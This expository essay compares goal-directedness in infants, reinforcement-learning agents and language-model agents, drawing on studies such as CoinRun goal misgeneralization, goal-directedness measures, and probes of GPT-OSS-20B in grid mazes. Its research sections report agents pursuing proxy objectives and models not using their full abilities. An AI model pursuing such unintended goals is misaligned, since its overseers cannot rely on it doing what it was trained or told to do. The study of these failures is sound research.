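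In 2012 Robert Hepach and colleagues tried to find out what children want when they help by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a child is aroused. The children's pupils widened when they saw an adult drop a crayon and fail to reach it. They narrowed again by the same amount whether the child was allowed to help or another adult helped instead. If the children had wanted to take part or get the credit, watching someone else help should have been less satisfying. This result resembles Batson's finding that empathic adults felt better when chance spared a stranger from shocks. It has the same weakness, because the sight that aroused the children disappeared once anybody returned the crayon.

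### Taking over another person's goal

Hepach's children may have cared more about the crayon than about the adult. According to the goal slippage proposal, an infant who recognises what someone is trying to do tends to adopt that outcome as her own goal. She represents the outcome but not whose goal it is. When she sees a man struggling to put books in a cabinet, she adopts the goal that the books should be in the cabinet and opens the door, whether or not she wants to benefit him.

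The proposal depends on how the infant represents the outcome. If she merely copied the man's desire to get a pencil, she would take the pencil for herself. On this proposal, she hands it over because she represents the outcome as the pencil being in his hand, and acts to bring that about.

This explanation of helping in people is the closest to Schaller's idea of a goal without a purpose, but its trigger is an unfinished action rather than empathy or a familiar face.

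An infant who wants to benefit the man and an infant who has adopted his goal would behave differently if he changed his mind. Suppose he stops reaching for the pencil and happily begins to read. An infant who wanted to benefit him would no longer have a reason to fetch it. One who had adopted his earlier goal might bring it anyway, or even protest at his giving up. The two infants would also behave differently if he were reaching for something that would hurt him, provided they understood the danger.

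Goal slippage doesn't easily explain why people don't complete every action they see. Adults often watch strangers struggle with suitcases and do nothing. Defenders of the proposal suggest that people usually suppress the goals they pick up from others. If so, adults should help more when their minds are occupied, because they have less attention left for suppressing those goals. Some of the experiments that Kvarven and colleagues combined occupied people's minds this way, and without instructions to follow emotion, there was no sign that intuition made people more cooperative. But these experiments measured whether people put money into a common pot, which is very different from finishing what someone else has started. A fairer test would give adults a long number to remember and measure whether they help a stranger who drops her pen.

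## Goals in reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers choose the rewards, so they know which ones shaped the agent's behaviour, whereas nobody knows exactly which rewards shaped an infant's helping. They can also repeat the training with one detail changed and record everything that happens inside the program. Even so, it is hard to tell whether such an agent is trying to achieve anything and, if so, what.

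### An agent that ran past its reward

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it from the images on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

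The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so it was not completely indifferent to it. But in training the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it in new places. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere.

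A different learning algorithm may also help. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, describes an agent that received rewards only in levels with the coin at the right. The agent then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information, and reportedly came to pursue the coin. The same rewards can therefore produce agents that behave very differently in a new setting.

In another game that Langosco and colleagues studied, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had. The sight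 of a key seems to have attracted the agent whether or not the key was useful.

### Whether going right is a goal

Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent as having learned the objective "move right". This summarises its behaviour well, but the objective is a represented goal only if something in the network stands for being farther right and helps to select moves because they lead there. The agent might instead have a set of routines in which a gap triggers a jump, an enemy triggers a dodge and open ground triggers running to the right. Either could explain its skill at getting past obstacles, just as Smith's mud wasps could repair most damage without an image of the finished funnel.

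Computer scientists have long made a similar distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes "reactive" agents, which follow rules linking conditions to actions, and "deliberative" agents, which reason with internal representations of their surroundings. Programmers who wrote such agents by hand knew which kind they were building, but a trained network can turn out to be either.

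Langosco and colleagues tested an agent made up of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is to come. During training, the critic's estimates help to correct the actor. These estimates were highest when the character stood at the end wall, and whether a coin was there made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, whereas an agent trying to be where the critic's estimate was highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

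Reaching the wall was therefore not the agent's goal, and the actor does not choose moves by looking for the situation the critic rates highest. But the actor could still represent a direction, as the fruit fly's FC2 cells seem to do, or it could equally be responding to each image as it comes. Under either explanation, it would run through the wall.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Several researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed an agent is from its behaviour alone. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take up Dennett's intentional stance and ask how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour. Their measure compares these predictions with random guesses. For a single decision, it is roughly:

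goal-directedness = average log(probability predicted for the action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To predict its choices, MacDermott and colleagues assume that it pursues the cheese more or less reliably:

probability of going towards the cheese = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

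If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it goes to the cheese. Setting β = log 2 best predicts this mouse's choices, giving a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 that it goes to the cheese. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

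A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The measure adds up the results across an agent's decisions, so a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

The measure also depends on how easy a goal is to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues gradually enlarged the goal area for a simulated agent on a small grid, the best possible agent's score on the measure fell. This makes sense because arriving somewhere is weak evidence of trying to get there if most routes lead there anyway.

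However, the measure uses only behaviour, so it gives the same score to a mouse that simply turns towards the smell of cheese and one that imagines eating the cheese and plans a route. Before the coin was moved, the measure also couldn't have revealed which objective the CoinRun agent had learned, because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predicted the same moves in the training levels.

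The result also depends on which possible goals the researchers consider. If they count an agent's own actions as a goal, any fully predictable agent gets the highest score for doing whatever it does. For example, it would be pointless to say that a language model is highly directed towards writing the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues accept these limits. They describe the score as a measure of evidence and point out that an agent can score low because nobody tested for the goal it has.

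### How fully a model uses its abilities

An agent can also score low because it is bad at the task. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a language model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

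A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks from a set of three, four or five simulated ones, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could find the height of a single block, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, towers built with the model's full measuring ability would average 16.8 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its score would be (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

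Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to full use. All eight measured each block fewer times when they had to build something than when they only had to find its height. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

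The written reasoning of these models can leave it unclear what drives them. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. This would seem lazy in a person, but Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish tasks quickly. Gemini might therefore have been balancing accuracy against another goal, or it might have been following a habit of moving on to the next step, and the transcript fits both explanations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, warn that interpreting such reasoning by hand is highly subjective.

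Persistence is ambiguous here too. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time, but the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. The researchers acknowledge that the count doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour. The main score doesn't either, because a model with a good enough routine for building towers would get full marks without representing the finished tower.

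### Changing what the outcome is worth

Everitt and colleagues also tried encouraging and discouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its full ability.

This slightly resembles outcome devaluation, because the discouraging message lowered the stated value of the result without changing how to achieve it. But language models learn from human writing, and people who have been told not to bother presumably write carelessly. The message could therefore have triggered careless work directly, regardless of the tower's value.

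A closer equivalent would involve two outcomes, as in the lever-and-chain experiments on rats. Researchers could tell a model that one exit of a maze leads to gold and the other to silver, and later tell it that gold has become worthless, without mentioning the exits. A model that had been heading for the first exit to get gold should now choose the other one. The researchers would have to vary which prize lay behind which exit and which prize lost its value, so that a preference for one side or one metal could not explain the results.

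Researchers can't test the CoinRun agent this way because they have no way to tell it that coins have become worthless. They could train it further with coins that reduce its score, but an agent without the goal of getting coins could pass that test too, just as a rat acting from habit could pass a test in which it still received the reward.

### Limits of judging by behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They say a score measures only how well a researcher's model of the situation fits the system. Several of their arguments concern MacDermott's example of a mouse.

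If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching eagerly for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott's measure gives both mice a score of zero. This case resembles Scheffler's example of the cat at the empty mousehole, and it shows that an agent can have a goal the measure can't detect. That is less of a problem for a researcher who treats the score as evidence, since one who suspects that the mouse wants cheese can put some in the maze.

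Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse's goal would be. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or later, or just to stop being hungry. No experiment could test every possible description, because the list is endless, but researchers can test any two against each other if they predict different behaviour. Manusky's experiment, for example, showed that mice with little training wanted a particular flavour rather than any drink.

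The calculations also quickly become unmanageable if two mice compete for the cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe how agents behave together in realistic simulations, without first defining their goals. But they accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them, and that a failure to measure something does not show it is absent.

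Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that behaviour can leave an agent's beliefs open even when its goal is known. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always tries to get the best result for patients. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works for the patients it normally sees. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI's understanding of how blood pressure affects the treatments could take at least two forms:

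| Treatment | Success in usual patients, on either understanding | Success with the drug, on the first understanding | Success with the drug, on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI chooses treatment B for its usual patients under either interpretation, but for the new patients it will choose B under the first and A under the second. No amount of data about the usual patients can show which treatment it will choose for the new ones, because both versions of the AI have behaved identically and got identical results.

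Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out a choice the AI might make in a new situation. This is more likely if the new condition was already common among the cases they observed, for example if most of the usual patients had that level of blood pressure. The limit applies to people who only watch. Someone who can give the AI simulated patients on the drug can see what it chooses, just as Langosco and colleagues learned more about their agent by moving the coin. But nobody can test every new situation in advance, which is one reason to look inside the agent.

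### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a player who looks ahead does much better. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards. It behaved as if it planned, although its designers had not given it an explicit model for predicting the results of its moves.

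Bush and colleagues tested whether an agent plans by using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They probed for concepts that would be useful for planning and decoded plans for moves the agent had not yet made. When they altered these plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed. They concluded that the agent does plan, and described this as the first evidence of its kind that did not rest on behaviour.

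This makes the link between model-free learning and habits less direct than it seemed in the experiments on rats. "Model-free" describes how an agent learns or what its designers built into it. A large enough network may learn to predict results on its own if that helps it earn rewards, so the CoinRun agent's model-free training doesn't prove that it runs on routines. Somebody would have to look for plans inside it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

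### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in writing before each move, then chose up, down, left or right.

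The researchers made 300 grids, from open spaces to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. The model made more mistakes as the grids became larger and the walls denser. In open grids, all its moves were on a shortest route, but in the densest mazes only about two-thirds were.

The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B's performance. The CoinRun agent would presumably have failed such a test, since it went right wherever the coin was. GPT-OSS-20B was evidently responding to the goal's location. But a simple rule such as "move closer to the goal unless a wall is in the way" would work equally well after a rotation, so the result doesn't show that the model planned its route.

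In other grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the others took it towards the key. A third set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

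Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the goal in its instructions. The key would then have triggered a routine, as keys seem to have done for the agent that chased pictures of them. However, the instructions for these grids also explained how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. The model may therefore have fetched the key because it wrongly expected to need it. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the grid contains no doors. If it still went for the key, this mistaken belief would be a much less likely explanation.

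Arghal and colleagues next trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe was correct about 70% of the time. It nearly always identified the goal's square, but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess at the position of the goal or the agent was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls. The model thus seems to have a rough map of the grid, with the goal and the agent in approximately the right places.

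If the model acts on a blurred map, some of its mistakes should be correct moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. This is a good reason not to treat every mistake as a sign that the model lacks a goal. But overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the probe had recovered the map the model was using. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct by chance.

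Arghal and colleagues also tested probes that predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best of these identified the next move 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before it had started. But accuracy on longer sequences fell after reasoning, with the probe getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases before reasoning and in fewer afterwards. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the whole route towards the immediate choice.

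Beating random guessing, which would get five moves right only about 0.1% of the time, is a low standard because routes through a grid are not random. An agent that moves right is more likely to move right again than to turn back, so a probe that detected only the first move and the general direction of the goal could do much better than chance. The results are fairly strong evidence that the model's activity contains its next move, and weaker evidence that it contains a plan.

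### Information that a probe can read

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. The network's activity may contain traces of the goal's position that play no part in choosing a move, just as a thermostat's casing expands in the warmth without affecting the heating.

Researchers can test whether a model uses information by changing that information and seeing what happens. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different first moves, then copied internal activity from one run into the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even in the layers and places where the probes had found the map. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only at certain places, such as the words describing the grid.

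The second result adds little to what the model's behaviour had already shown, that it responds to the grid, because replacing its activity for the grid's description at every layer is almost the same as giving it a different grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that changing one layer is not enough because the information is spread over many. They may be right, but they have not shown that the map their probes decoded guides the model's moves, and they say that the causal link remains an open question. There is better evidence that the Sokoban agent's plans and the fruit fly's FC2 signal guide behaviour, because researchers changed behaviour by altering them.

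Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all. They argue that two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different internal states, and that a goal may depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it represents only something yellow. To illustrate the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that classifiers given a network's raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task it had learned.

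The experiment shows that a code shared by many separately trained networks can be hard to find. But Bush and Arghal each studied the activity of a single trained system, and a goal could have a stable code within one network even if other networks code it differently. Sorting points into two groups is also an odd example of a goal, because the networks had no outcome to bring about. The mouse example raises a more serious problem, since a probe for "cheese" might succeed by detecting the brain's representation of yellow, and only a test with yellow soap would reveal the mistake.

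### Moral status and artificial agency

Some philosophers hold that a system's interests could matter morally if it is an agent with desires, even if it feels nothing. On this view, people might wrong an artificial agent by frustrating its desires. Defenders of the view therefore need evidence that the agent has desires, and behaviour that looks goal-directed isn't enough. If it were, the view would imply that people might also wrong a homing missile by making it miss, or the CoinRun agent by using a pit to stop it from going right.

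A represented goal may not be enough for moral status either. A thermostat's dial setting is much like a goal in the minimal sense, but few people would say that turning the dial back wrongs the thermostat. Someone who ties moral status to agency therefore has to say what else a desire requires. One plausible requirement is that the system represents outcomes as better or worse for it and changes its actions when the value of those outcomes changes. Researchers can examine this with a devaluation test.

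With language models, it is also hard to tell whether a goal belongs to the model or only to its instructions. GPT-OSS-20B headed for a square because it was instructed to, and it would presumably have headed for another if instructed differently. Everitt's measure likewise covers only the goal that a model receives in its instructions. Nobody asked GPT-OSS-20B to collect useless keys, so its attraction to them is more plausibly its own, though it may be only a habit.
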